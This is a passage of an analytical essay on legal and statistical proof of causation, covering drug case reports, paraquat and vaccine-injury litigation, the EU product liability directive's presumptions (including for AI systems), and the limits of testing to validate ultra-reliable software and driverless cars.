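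In the third kind, doctors reproduce the injury in a test. If they suspect that a drug makes a patient's skin react to sunlight, they can apply the drug to small patches of skin and expose some of those patches to ultraviolet light, with drug-free patches for comparison. The fourth kind is an infection with a live organism from the product. For instance, if a patient develops mumps after a mumps vaccine, a laboratory can tell from the virus's genes whether it is the vaccine strain or one that was already circulating.

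If the patient is the plaintiff, evidence like this proves general and specific causation together. It does not show how large the risk is, and Aronson and Hauben agree that measuring the risk still takes a study. But few contested lawsuits involve such injuries. A stroke or a common tumour looks much the same whatever caused it, and so does a psychotic episode in someone who has been talking to a chatbot.

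### The paraquat verdict

Richard Ferebee, who worked at a federal agricultural research centre in Maryland, regularly sprayed diluted paraquat, a weedkiller, from 1977 to 1979 and often got it on his skin. Once he spent several hours walking behind a tractor that drenched his head and arms, and another time a faulty sprayer leaked all over his trousers. He became increasingly short of breath. Doctors diagnosed pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, in November 1979, and he died in March 1982. His children and estate argued that Chevron, which distributed paraquat, should have warned that it could cause lung disease through the skin. The first jury could not agree, and the second awarded $60,000. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the award in *Ferebee v. Chevron Chemical Co* (Mikva, 1984).

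The family's experts, Muhammad Yusuf and Ronald Crystal, were doctors who had treated Ferebee. Crystal was a lung specialist at the National Institutes of Health. The trial court's *Memorandum and Order* records that Ferebee's doctors had ruled out all other known causes. Crystal also compared Ferebee's illness with three earlier cases. One of Chevron's experts replied that the disease was idiopathic, meaning that its cause was unknown, and another calculated that not enough paraquat could have passed through Ferebee's skin to cause it. The company added that nobody had documented the disease in a worker who got diluted paraquat on unbroken skin.

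Mikva held that a doctor may testify to a cause before animal or population studies have clearly established it. He also wrote that judges have no special competence in such questions and that, "if experts are willing to testify that such a link exists", the jury should decide. Since *Daubert*, an expert's willingness to testify has not been enough to put the question before a jury.

Ferebee's evidence was better than that sentence suggests. Schachtman Law's *The Recrudescence of Ferebee*, which is hostile to how courts have used the decision, points out that scientists already knew that paraquat scars the lungs, largely from reports of people who developed the disease soon after swallowing the chemical, with support from animal studies. Both sides also agreed that paraquat could damage the lungs however it entered the body. As in *Westberry*, the parties disagreed mainly about whether the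 plaintiff had absorbed enough.

The evidence on that question was mixed. Most of the reported victims had died quickly, whereas Ferebee lived for more than two years after his diagnosis. He had also been somewhat short of breath before he used paraquat. Ruling out the known causes did not exclude idiopathic fibrosis. The verdict was reasonable, but the case was closer than Mikva made it sound.

*Ferebee* is weak authority on Rule 702 because both courts applied Maryland law and neither mentioned the rule. In 1988 the same appeals court declined to follow it in *Richardson v. Richardson-Merrell*, a Bendectin case, because scientists had by then studied Bendectin for 20 years. The decision still supports the narrower point that a court need not wait for epidemiology if other evidence has already established what a substance does, and Schachtman Law accepts that point. Some judges still cite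 *Ferebee* for broader points. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, relied on it in *Willis Electric v. Polygroup* when it let the jury judge the assumptions behind an expert's method, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 amendment to Rule 702.

### Case reports in court since *Daubert*

Judges now rarely accept case reports as the only proof of general causation, as most of the Parlodel plaintiffs found. Critics single out *Bee v. Novartis* as an exception. Brian Bee, who had osteoporosis and an inflammatory disease of the spine, took the bone drug Fosamax, then Novartis's Aredia, then its Zometa, between 1997 and 2004, according to Midpage's *Bee v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp* (2014). He developed osteonecrosis of the jaw, in which the bone dies. The judge refused to end his case before trial in *Bee et al v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (Bianco,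 2014).

The ruling has some merit, because the condition is rare enough for a cluster of cases to be substantial evidence. Novartis had also changed its warnings in 2003 and 2004 after the first reports of jaw damage, although a company may warn of a risk it only suspects. But the condition also occurs without these drugs, for example after radiation treatment of the jaw, so it is not a true signature. Fosamax, which another company sells, belongs to the same class of drugs as Aredia and Zometa. Even if case reports show that the class can destroy bone in the jaw, they do not show which of the three drugs harmed Bee.

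Plaintiffs sometimes also cite *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that had played down reports of harm. Some users of Matrixx's cold remedy, Zicam, said they had lost their sense of smell. Investors sued, alleging that the company had issued optimistic forecasts without disclosing these reports. Matrixx answered that the reports were not statistically significant evidence. The Court held unanimously that the investors did not have to allege that Zicam caused the loss of smell.

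The decision concerns what investors would want to know. As Schachtman Law explains, the FDA can act against a product on evidence well short of proof, and the shares may then fall even if the product is harmless. A 10% chance that a company will lose its main product matters a great deal to someone buying its shares, even though a plaintiff who showed only a 10% chance that the product caused an injury would fall far short of the civil standard. Zicam users who sued over their own loss of smell did poorly. Millions of people took Zicam for colds, which often cause loss of smell themselves. In 2006 a federal judge in Alabama excluded one such plaintiff's expert because the expert's opinion was untested and had no known error rate.

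Regulators have relied on case reports much more than courts have. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of withdrawals between 1953 and 2013, but for only 35% since 2000. These figures do not show how often the reports were right, because a regulator may withdraw a drug as a precaution, and the drug might never be studied further.

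### Following up the first reports

Venning, a medical officer at the British health department, tried to find out how often such reports proved right. He searched the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals for the first reports of new drug reactions, choosing that year partly to leave plenty of time for later research. Of the 52 reports he found, five were deliberate investigations and 47 were essentially anecdotes. He first judged whether each anecdote was convincing on its face. If he had any reasonable doubt, he looked for confirmation from the next 18 years in textbooks, two literature databases and the health department's files.

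| Type of report | Reports | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reaction, local reaction, or known reaction to a new form of the drug | 14 | 14 |
| Other reaction with good evidence at the time | 14 | 14 |
| Reaction without good evidence at the time | 19 | 7 |
| All anecdotal reports | 47 | 35 |

In the second row, the good evidence came from a rechallenge in five reports and from known pharmacology in eight. The last report was the one on degraded tetracycline.

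The total of 35 out of 47, or 74%, does not measure how often the first reports survived testing, because Venning counted 28 of the reports as correct on the grounds that he found them persuasive when he read them, without requiring later research to confirm them. He followed up only the other 19, of which 7, or 37%, proved right. With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 62%, which leaves open whether such a report is more likely to be right than wrong.

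Some of the 12 unconfirmed reports may still have been correct. Eight described rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and nobody had published another case with the same drug. The lack of further cases counts against these reports, although some of the reactions may be real but extremely rare. The other four described common problems, such as hair loss in women taking the contraceptive pill. More reports of hair loss appeared, but they could not show whether the pill was the cause, because many women lose hair without taking it.

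Yoon Loke, a clinical pharmacologist, and three colleagues, including Aronson, published a second follow-up in 2006. They took 63 suspected reactions from case reports published in five medical journals in 1997, excluding any reactions already described. They then searched for later studies up to 2003 and found no detailed evaluation of 52 of the 63. Controlled studies supported only three. One British drug reference book added 15 of the suspected reactions to its entries, although researchers had confirmed only one of them.

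The team concluded that published case reports were of limited value. A reply on the journal's website, *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed* (2011), objected that the purpose of a report is to raise a suspicion for others to test. The reply is right that a lack of follow-up reflects more on researchers than on the reports. If the three supported reactions are real and the other eight evaluated are not, anywhere from 3 (5%) to 55 (87%) of the 63 reports could be true, depending on the 52 that nobody tested.

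In a newer follow-up, Loke and colleagues (2024) checked suspected reactions that researchers had found by searching databases of reports for statistical patterns. Researchers usually compare a reaction's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about other drugs. If liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about one drug and 0.5% of the reports about others, the ratio is 4, and a researcher may announce a possible new reaction. Loke's group identified 56 such announcements from 2017 to 2021, covering 24 drugs, and by June 2023 had found no study that confirmed any of them. One study of pregnant women contradicted a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage. Some of the announcements were only two years old, so researchers had had little time to test them.

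This method is especially prone to false alarms because a researcher can make hundreds of comparisons quickly. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 comparisons of harmless drugs will produce about 50. Loke and colleagues also describe two attempts to check the ratios against better evidence. One compared the ratios for 125 effects of six drugs with the results of systematic reviews and found only a weak correlation. The other found a significant correlation, but it used 15 reactions that were so well established that European regulators had already acted on them.

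Venning's later work has a similar limitation. In *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (1983), he traced the history of 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote. Because he started with reactions that had proved real, this shows that doctors discover many real reactions through case reports, but not that most case reports describe real reactions. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. IV* (1983) found that when formal studies confirmed a reaction, they were mainly case-control studies or others that started from the disease.

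A judge should therefore not treat 74%, 37% or 5% as the reliability of a case report. Journal editors had also accepted all the reports in the 1982 and 2006 studies, whereas anyone can send an account to a regulator's database. Venning's results give some reason to ask whether a particular report has supporting evidence, such as a rechallenge or an illness that is otherwise almost unknown.

One of his 19 doubtful reports linked a heart attack to the contraceptive pill in 1963. The report proved right, but researchers took seven years to verify the link and 13 to convince the profession. A woman who sued in 1965 would have been right about general causation but would have had almost no way to prove it.

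## Legal schemes that do not require population studies

When research comes too late, as it did for early users of the contraceptive pill, ordinary courts leave the loss with the injured person, but some legal systems shift it to others. The United States has a separate programme for claims of vaccine injury, and the European Union directs its courts to presume causation in some cases where complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

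### The American vaccine programme

In the early 1980s many parents sued the makers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Congress feared the lawsuits would cause shortages, and in 1986 it created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains, a person files a claim against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer, and does not have to show that anyone did anything wrong. One of eight special masters, who act much like judges, decides the claim without a jury. In return, claimants generally can't sue the manufacturer for more than $1,000 without first going through the programme. Those who reject the outcome may sue, but they face the ordinary rules on expert evidence, and the law bars most claims over unavoidable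 side effects.

The easier way to win is through the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and the period after vaccination in which each injury must begin. One entry for the flu vaccine is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes weakness and sometimes paralysis, if it begins 3 to 42 days after vaccination. If a claim matches an entry, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury, and the government must prove otherwise to avoid paying. It cannot do so by arguing that the illness was idiopathic, meaning that its cause is unknown, because the statute excludes that defence.

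Some people therefore receive compensation under the Table for illnesses that the vaccine did not cause. Roughly 15 people in a million develop Guillain-Barré syndrome each year, so about 15 × 40/365, or 1.6 in a million, would develop it in any 40-day period without a vaccine. US health officials have estimated that a flu vaccine adds one or two cases per million doses. On these figures, around half of the people who qualify would have fallen ill anyway, but nobody can identify which people they are.

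### The three parts of the *Althen* test

People whose injuries are not on the Table have to prove causation. Margaret Althen received tetanus and hepatitis A vaccines on March 28, 1997. Eighteen days later she went to a doctor with a headache, painful eye movements and blurred vision, and within four days she had lost the sight in her right eye. Her doctors eventually diagnosed a disorder that strips the protective coating from nerves, and a neurologist testified that the tetanus vaccine had caused it. The special master rejected her claim because she had no peer-reviewed literature suggesting even a potential link.

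In *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the programme, ruled for the claimant. Judge Mayer required three things: a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine was the reason for the injury, and suitable timing. The first corresponds roughly to general causation and the second to specific causation. Neither timing alone nor simply ruling out other causes is enough. A claimant who proves all three wins unless the government proves that something else caused the injury.

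Mayer kept the standard of proof at more likely than not, but he held that a doctor's opinion could meet it without any published study, even for a connection "hitherto unproven in medicine". He wrote that Congress wanted close cases decided in favor of the injured, and he quoted an earlier decision that claimants need not prove a specific biological mechanism. Jones had taken almost the opposite position when she reversed Maxine Black's award for fibromyalgia.

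The test's weakness is that its parts overlap. Vaccines work by provoking the immune system, so an expert can construct a theory connecting almost any vaccine with almost any autoimmune disease. These diseases can take days or weeks to develop, so the timing will also fit in many cases. That leaves only the second part to distinguish people harmed by the vaccine from those who fell ill by coincidence.

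### How the test loosened and tightened

A year later the court considered what a claimant needs for that second part. Rose Capizzano developed rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints, soon after a dose of hepatitis B vaccine. The chief special master accepted that the vaccine could cause the disease but was not persuaded that it had caused hers. He wanted population studies, a rechallenge, a biological marker or genetic predisposition, or general acceptance among doctors or scientists. The Federal Circuit set aside his decision as inconsistent with *Althen*, holding that he could not require any of these and should have given more weight to the doctors who had treated her.

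This decision loosened the test considerably, because the four items include most of the evidence that could have shown whether her arthritis was a coincidence. Her doctors knew her history well, but doctors who treat arthritis rarely find out whether a vaccine caused it.

*Andreu* (2009) reached the same result. A baby began having seizures the day after a DTP vaccination. According to FindLaw's *Andreu v. Sec'y. of Health & Human Servs., No. 2008-5184* (2009), the special master was wrong to find the testimony of the baby's doctors insufficient and to demand conclusive proof from the medical literature.

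The court began to tighten the test in *Moberly* (2010), which also concerned a child with seizures after DTP. It upheld the denial of compensation and held that a claimant must show that the vaccine probably caused the injury, not just that it plausibly did.

*Boatmon* (2019) applied this to the medical theory itself. A baby died in his sleep the day after routine vaccinations, and doctors attributed the death to sudden infant death syndrome, meaning they could not explain it. His parents' expert relied on the accepted idea that such deaths occur when a vulnerable baby meets an outside stress, such as sleeping face down, at a critical age. He proposed that vaccination was another such stress, because it releases immune signals that might suppress the baby's drive to breathe. The special master found this theory plausible and awarded compensation. The Federal Circuit agreed with a lower court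 that plausibility was too weak a standard and that the theory had to be sound and reliable.

The timing was much weaker evidence than it must have seemed to the parents. Suppose that 1 baby in 2,500 dies this way, that the deaths fall evenly over the first 180 days, and that four million babies each have three vaccination days in that period. The number who die on the day after a vaccination by chance is then

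4,000,000 × 3 × (1/2,500) × (1/180) ≈ 27 a year

so a special master who relied on the interval alone could expect many such claims even if vaccines never caused a death.

Recent claimants have found the tighter standard hard to meet. In *White v. HHS* (2025), the Federal Circuit rejected a claimant's argument that he was entitled to compensation because the evidence was evenly balanced, and it upheld the special master's findings against him on both the medical theory and the timing. LAW.co's *Cote v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2026) reports a decision that upheld the denial of a claim over rheumatoid arthritis after hepatitis B or flu vaccination, although the claimant in *Capizzano* had persuaded a special master that the hepatitis B vaccine could cause the disease. Claimants still do not need a population study, but their experts can no longer rely on a theory that is merely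 possible.

Genetic research supports the change. *De-novo mutations of the sodium channel gene SCN1A in alleged vaccine encephalopathy* (Berkovic et al., 2006) tested 14 patients whose seizures and brain damage had been blamed on whooping-cough vaccination. Eleven had mutations in SCN1A, a gene associated with Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy. Vaccination, or the fever it can cause, might have brought on the first seizure, but these children would very probably have developed the disease anyway. Some of the 1,274 DTP claims the programme has paid may have involved the same disorder. In *Oliver v. Sec'y of Health & Human Servs* (2018), the Federal Circuit upheld the denial of a claim involving a child who had a mutation in this gene and whose seizures began within hours of vaccination.

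### Claims, awards and recent changes

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) helps run the programme. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) counts 30,096 claims from 1988 to August 1, 2026. Of the 26,670 that have ended, 13,310 led to payment and 13,360 were dismissed. The programme has paid out about $5.6 billion.

The even split is misleading because nearly a third of the dismissals came in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. These were mostly claims by families who blamed vaccines for autism, and they were dismissed after special masters had rejected all six test cases. The families did not need a population study to win, but good population studies existed and contradicted their claims. In fiscal year 2025, 80% of resolved claims (1,049 of 1,307) led to payment.

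Few paid claims require a special master to decide causation under *Althen*. Of the 11,050 paid claims filed from 2006 to 2024, the government conceded 4,010 and settled 6,506. Only 534, under 5%, followed a contested decision. Three-quarters of the paid claims listed the flu vaccine first, and many of these were for shoulder injuries caused by the injection itself, which the Table has covered since 2017. HRSA warns that a settlement is not a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. It also estimates that about one person is paid per million doses, but its own totals of 11,050 paid claims and 5.65 billion doses give almost two.

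The health secretary can change the Table by regulation, so its reliability depends on who holds that office. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines who became secretary in 2025, promised that July to overhaul the programme. In January 2026 he removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises him on it, according to *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program*, an article in The Defender that cites the news site STAT. The Defender is published by the anti-vaccine group Kennedy co-founded. In May the Congressional Research Service noted press speculation that he might add autism to the Table, and said that opponents could challenge such a change in court. If the change survived, it would create a presumption in favour of the theory that the special masters had rejected on the evidence.

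The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* describes further measures he announced in October, including a federal clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries. Paying doctors, like a news story, could increase the number of reports without any increase in injuries.

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a different programme, which also pays without proof of fault but requires compelling and reliable scientific evidence of causation. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), the programme had found 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible by June 1, 2026, or less than 2%. Many people failed to submit the required medical records, so the stricter standard does not fully explain the low rate.

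### Who pays for a mistake

When a civil court wrongly blames a product, the manufacturer pays full damages and may stop selling something useful. The maker of Bendectin withdrew it in 1983 under pressure from lawsuits, although later studies found no increase in birth defects.

The vaccine programme spreads the cost of mistaken awards across all doses. It funds awards through a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents (HRSA, 2025). In fiscal year 2025 it spent about $207 million, including lawyers' fees. Manufacturers distributed around 300 million doses a year from 2006 to 2024, so the programme costs about 70 cents a dose. If half of this went to people who would have fallen ill anyway, the mistakes would cost about 35 cents a dose, and no manufacturer would have to withdraw a vaccine because of them.

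The government urges people to accept vaccines partly to protect others, and it has taken away most of their right to sue, so it is also fair to make their claims easier to prove in return. Apart from the expense covered by the tax, the main drawback is the effect on public opinion, since campaigners can present an award as official proof that a vaccine is dangerous. HRSA's warning about settlements is accurate, but a headline about a large award is unlikely to include it.

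### Hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis

In Europe, the same question arose in an ordinary lawsuit against a manufacturer. A Frenchman whom the courts call Mr W received three doses of Sanofi Pasteur's hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. His symptoms began in August, and in November 2000 doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages nerves in the brain and spinal cord. He sued in 2006 and died in 2011. An appeals court in Paris dismissed the case because there was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what kind of proof European law allowed.

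When *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) was decided, product liability rules required the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The court held that national judges may nevertheless accept circumstantial evidence when medical research neither establishes nor rules out a link between the vaccine and the disease. According to the law firm Allen & Overy, this evidence must be "serious, specific and consistent". Examples include a short interval between vaccination and illness, no personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of similar reports. The judge must still consider the manufacturer's evidence and find that a defect in the vaccine is the most plausible explanation.

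The court forbade countries from adopting a rule that certain facts, such as a short interval and a clean medical history, always prove causation. An American special master must presume causation when a claim fits the Table, but a European judge in a product liability case has to weigh each claim individually.

Some newspapers reported that the court had cleared the way for a flood of spurious claims. In *Vaccination claims*, the solicitor Peter Todd thought a careful reading gave claimants some grounds for optimism. *C-621/15*, a commentary for the Medical Law Review, accuses the court of distorting science and of indifference to how scientists learn about vaccines. It warns that such rulings may encourage distrust of vaccines.

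The commentary has a point about the court's starting condition. Research can never completely rule out a rare effect, so a judge can say of almost any vaccine and disease that science has not settled the matter. The court's three examples are also poor at identifying a real effect:

- France vaccinated more than 20 million people against hepatitis B in the 1990s. If 4 in 100,000 people develop multiple sclerosis each year, about 130 of those 20 million would first have symptoms within two months of a given dose by chance.
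- Between 92 and 95% of patients have no family history of the disease, so its absence multiplies the odds that the vaccine was responsible by at most 1/0.92, or 1.09.
- Those 130 patients could produce a significant number of reports without the vaccine having harmed any of them.

In October 2017 the Cour de cassation upheld the dismissal of the W family's case, holding that the Paris judges were entitled to find the evidence too weak. The judges had reasoned that the cause of multiple sclerosis is unknown, that most patients have no family history, and that the disease probably develops for months or years before the first symptom. French law has been more generous to claimants when the state pays. In 2007 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, found the state responsible for the multiple sclerosis of a hospital worker who had fallen ill soon after a compulsory hepatitis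 B vaccination.

Most population studies also favour the manufacturer. *Hepatitis B Vaccination and the Risk of Multiple Sclerosis* (Ascherio et al., 2001) compared 192 American nurses who had the disease with 645 women who did not. The relative risk was 0.9 (confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6). Even at the top of that range, the probability that the vaccine caused a given case would be only 0.6/1.6, or 38%. *Recombinant hepatitis B vaccine and the risk of multiple sclerosis* (Hernán et al., 2004) found an odds ratio of 3.1 in British medical records, which would give a probability of 68%. However, only 11 of the 163 patients had received the vaccine in the preceding three years.

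A larger American study found no lasting increase. *Vaccines and the Risk of Multiple Sclerosis and Other Central Nervous System Demyelinating Diseases* (Langer-Gould and colleagues, 2014) compared 780 patients with 3,885 other people and reported an odds ratio of 1.12 for hepatitis B vaccine. But among people under 50, the odds of a first attack roughly doubled in the 30 days after a vaccine of any kind. The researchers suggested that vaccination may bring on symptoms early in people who already have the disease. This might describe Mr W, whose symptoms began within weeks of his third dose. If so, the vaccine would have made his illness start earlier but would not have caused it.

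### The European presumption

The European Union (2024) has since replaced those rules with a new Product Liability Directive, partly because injured people struggle to gather evidence about technically and scientifically complex products. Manufacturers remain liable without fault. Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but it adds several presumptions. For instance, a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence despite a court order. It must also presume the causal link if the claimant has shown that the product is defective and that the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.

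Article 10(4) contains the broadest presumption. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence. The claimant must face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or causal link, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and must show that it is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

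Recital 48, part of the explanatory preamble, gives two examples of a complex causal link: the link between a medicine or food and a disease, and a link that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The drafters thus treated a missing explanation of an AI system much like missing research on a medicine. The claimant has to argue that proving the link is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove that difficulty or explain which features of the system cause it.

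The presumption's effect depends on the country and on what judges take "likely" to mean. According to the recital, national law often requires a high degree of probability, and in those countries the presumption could help claimants a great deal. It may change little where courts already require only a probability above 50%.

It would probably have changed nothing in the W case. The family could have argued that the link was complex, but they would still have had to show it was likely, and most of the population studies suggest otherwise. A claimant should not be able to call proof excessively difficult merely because researchers have looked for the effect and mostly failed to find it.

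The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the old rules. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, and Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025.

### The case for presuming causation

The best argument for a presumption is that it gives manufacturers a reason to keep records and look for harms early. A manufacturer usually knows more about its product than anyone else and is better able to pay for research, but if a claim fails whenever the research is missing, the manufacturer benefits from not doing it. Matthias Kullas of the think tank cep makes a related argument in *AI Liability*, which discusses a separate European proposal on AI that has since been withdrawn. He supports a presumption of causation because AI systems are complex and opaque, and because it would put injured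 people on an equal footing with the companies.

A presumption only decides who loses when evidence is missing. For a rare harm, the manufacturer may be no better able to prove its case than the claimant, since even a large trial can miss the harm. If a court presumes causation from a clean medical history and a short interval between dose and illness, it will compensate many people who fell ill by chance, because they often have both. The American programme can tolerate this because, even if half its money went to such people, the mistakes would add only about 35 cents to the cost of a dose. Under the European directive the manufacturer pays, and a finding that its product is defective may lead to more claims or to the product's withdrawal.

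A presumption against a manufacturer is therefore easiest to defend when the manufacturer could have kept the missing evidence and did not. If a company deletes the records of what its AI system did, it is fair for the company to bear the resulting uncertainty. The same treatment is harder to justify when the company has disclosed everything it has and neither side could have studied the harm. In that case, the company relies for protection on the requirement that causation be likely, and a judge who accepts timing alone as enough to meet that requirement removes most of the protection.

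## Examining software when its failures cannot be counted

Engineers were arguing about how to prove software safe without failures to count long before the question came up for AI. By the early 1990s computers were flying airliners, and the usual requirement for a critical aircraft system was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this requirement was reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But Littlewood and Strigini did not think anyone could show that a complex program met the requirement.

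### Why testing takes too long

By the rule of three, a tester needs 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one computer, to show with 95% confidence that software fails no more than once per billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

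Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayes' rule. Suppose that an engineer has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for T hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure. The engineer can justify a higher estimate only with strong grounds for confidence before the test begins.

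Programmers also repair bugs as they find them, but reaching the required reliability this way can take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

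Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, probably in part because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for others.

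Certifiers knew about the problem. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could support one, and relied on good practice instead. They objected that good practice falls far short of the assurance the requirement calls for. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, also recognizes that such testing can hardly show ultra-high reliability.

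### The miles a driverless car needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Let R be the probability that a car drives one mile without a fatality. If it drives n miles without one, the confidence C that it is at least this reliable is

C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. For a car to match them with 95% confidence,

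n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years, assuming no deaths. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and at the rate its fleet was growing, the total has probably passed 275 million since. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death counts in the comparison because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where a driver was not at fault. At the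 human rate, 127 million miles would produce about 1.4 deaths, so one or two deaths would be weak evidence either way.

Injuries are easier to count. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a self-driving car's injury rate is no higher. Waymo's own comparisons show far fewer serious injuries than human drivers would have caused.

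The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini as saying that the RAND conclusion is right if that assumption holds and accident-free driving is the only evidence. Waymo regularly updates its software and moves into new cities, so miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the current one.

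### Evidence other than testing

Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence that might justify confidence in a program, including the developer's record. If a company's method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and an engineer starts with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next program will miss its target. The formula also assumes that the new program is similar to the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure the similarity. Littlewood and Strigini asked, for example, how similar an automatic landing system is to a system that controls the whole flight.

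A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can cover every input, which testing cannot. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that in 1993 they could not yet do so for any problem. A proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct one applies to a formal description, which may omit something important about the real system. Johnson and Butler were keener on proofs. In *Design for Validation*, they argued that life-critical systems demand proofs, but that these are practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind.

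Simple designs and small changes help too, though less than they do in other engineering. A bridge builder can allow for uncertainty by making a beam stronger than it needs to be. Software has no obvious equivalent, because it can work under heavy use and then fail on one unusual combination of inputs. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

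Their most practical suggestion was to design systems that do not need such reliable software. British nuclear guidance, for example, told engineers to assume that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that needs more protection than that must get it from a separate safety system. This approach is more convincing than the other options because nobody has to predict a complex program's failure rate to nine decimal places.

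Littlewood and Strigini still believed their main argument when they looked back on it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to trust the simulator. Proof methods had improved, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also wished they had said more about the probability that a program has no faults. An engineer who is 99% sure that a program has no dangerous faults can put the chance of a dangerous failure at no more than 1%, however long it runs. Reading the code can support a claim like this, whereas a few thousand hours of testing support only a weak claim about the failure rate.

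### What investigators found in Toyota's software

In court, by contrast, the plaintiff usually claims that the software has already failed. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Many drivers said their cars had sped up without either problem and blamed the electronic throttle, in which a computer controls how much air enters the engine. At Congress's request, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated with help from NASA engineers.

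They reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could open the throttle wide enough to explain the dangerous incidents. NASA added that not finding proof of such a fault did not mean that one could not occur. This caution was justified, because Butler and Finelli, also at NASA, had shown how little a feasible amount of testing can rule out.

Experts for the people suing Toyota later spent much longer studying the source code. Programmers had written it and other programmers could read it, unlike the numbers inside a learned network. *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices, & Products Liability Litigation* (Selna, 2013) describes their findings on the 2005 Camry. The software ran as a set of tasks. One large task, which the experts called Task X, calculated the throttle angle, monitored the system for failures and switched on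 the fail-safes. A bug or a hardware fault could corrupt the computer's memory and stop a task, and most tasks could stop without the system detecting it. If Task X stopped, the throttle stayed at its last angle. The fail-safe would then respond only if the driver took her foot completely off the brake for about a fifth of a second, which a frightened driver might never do.

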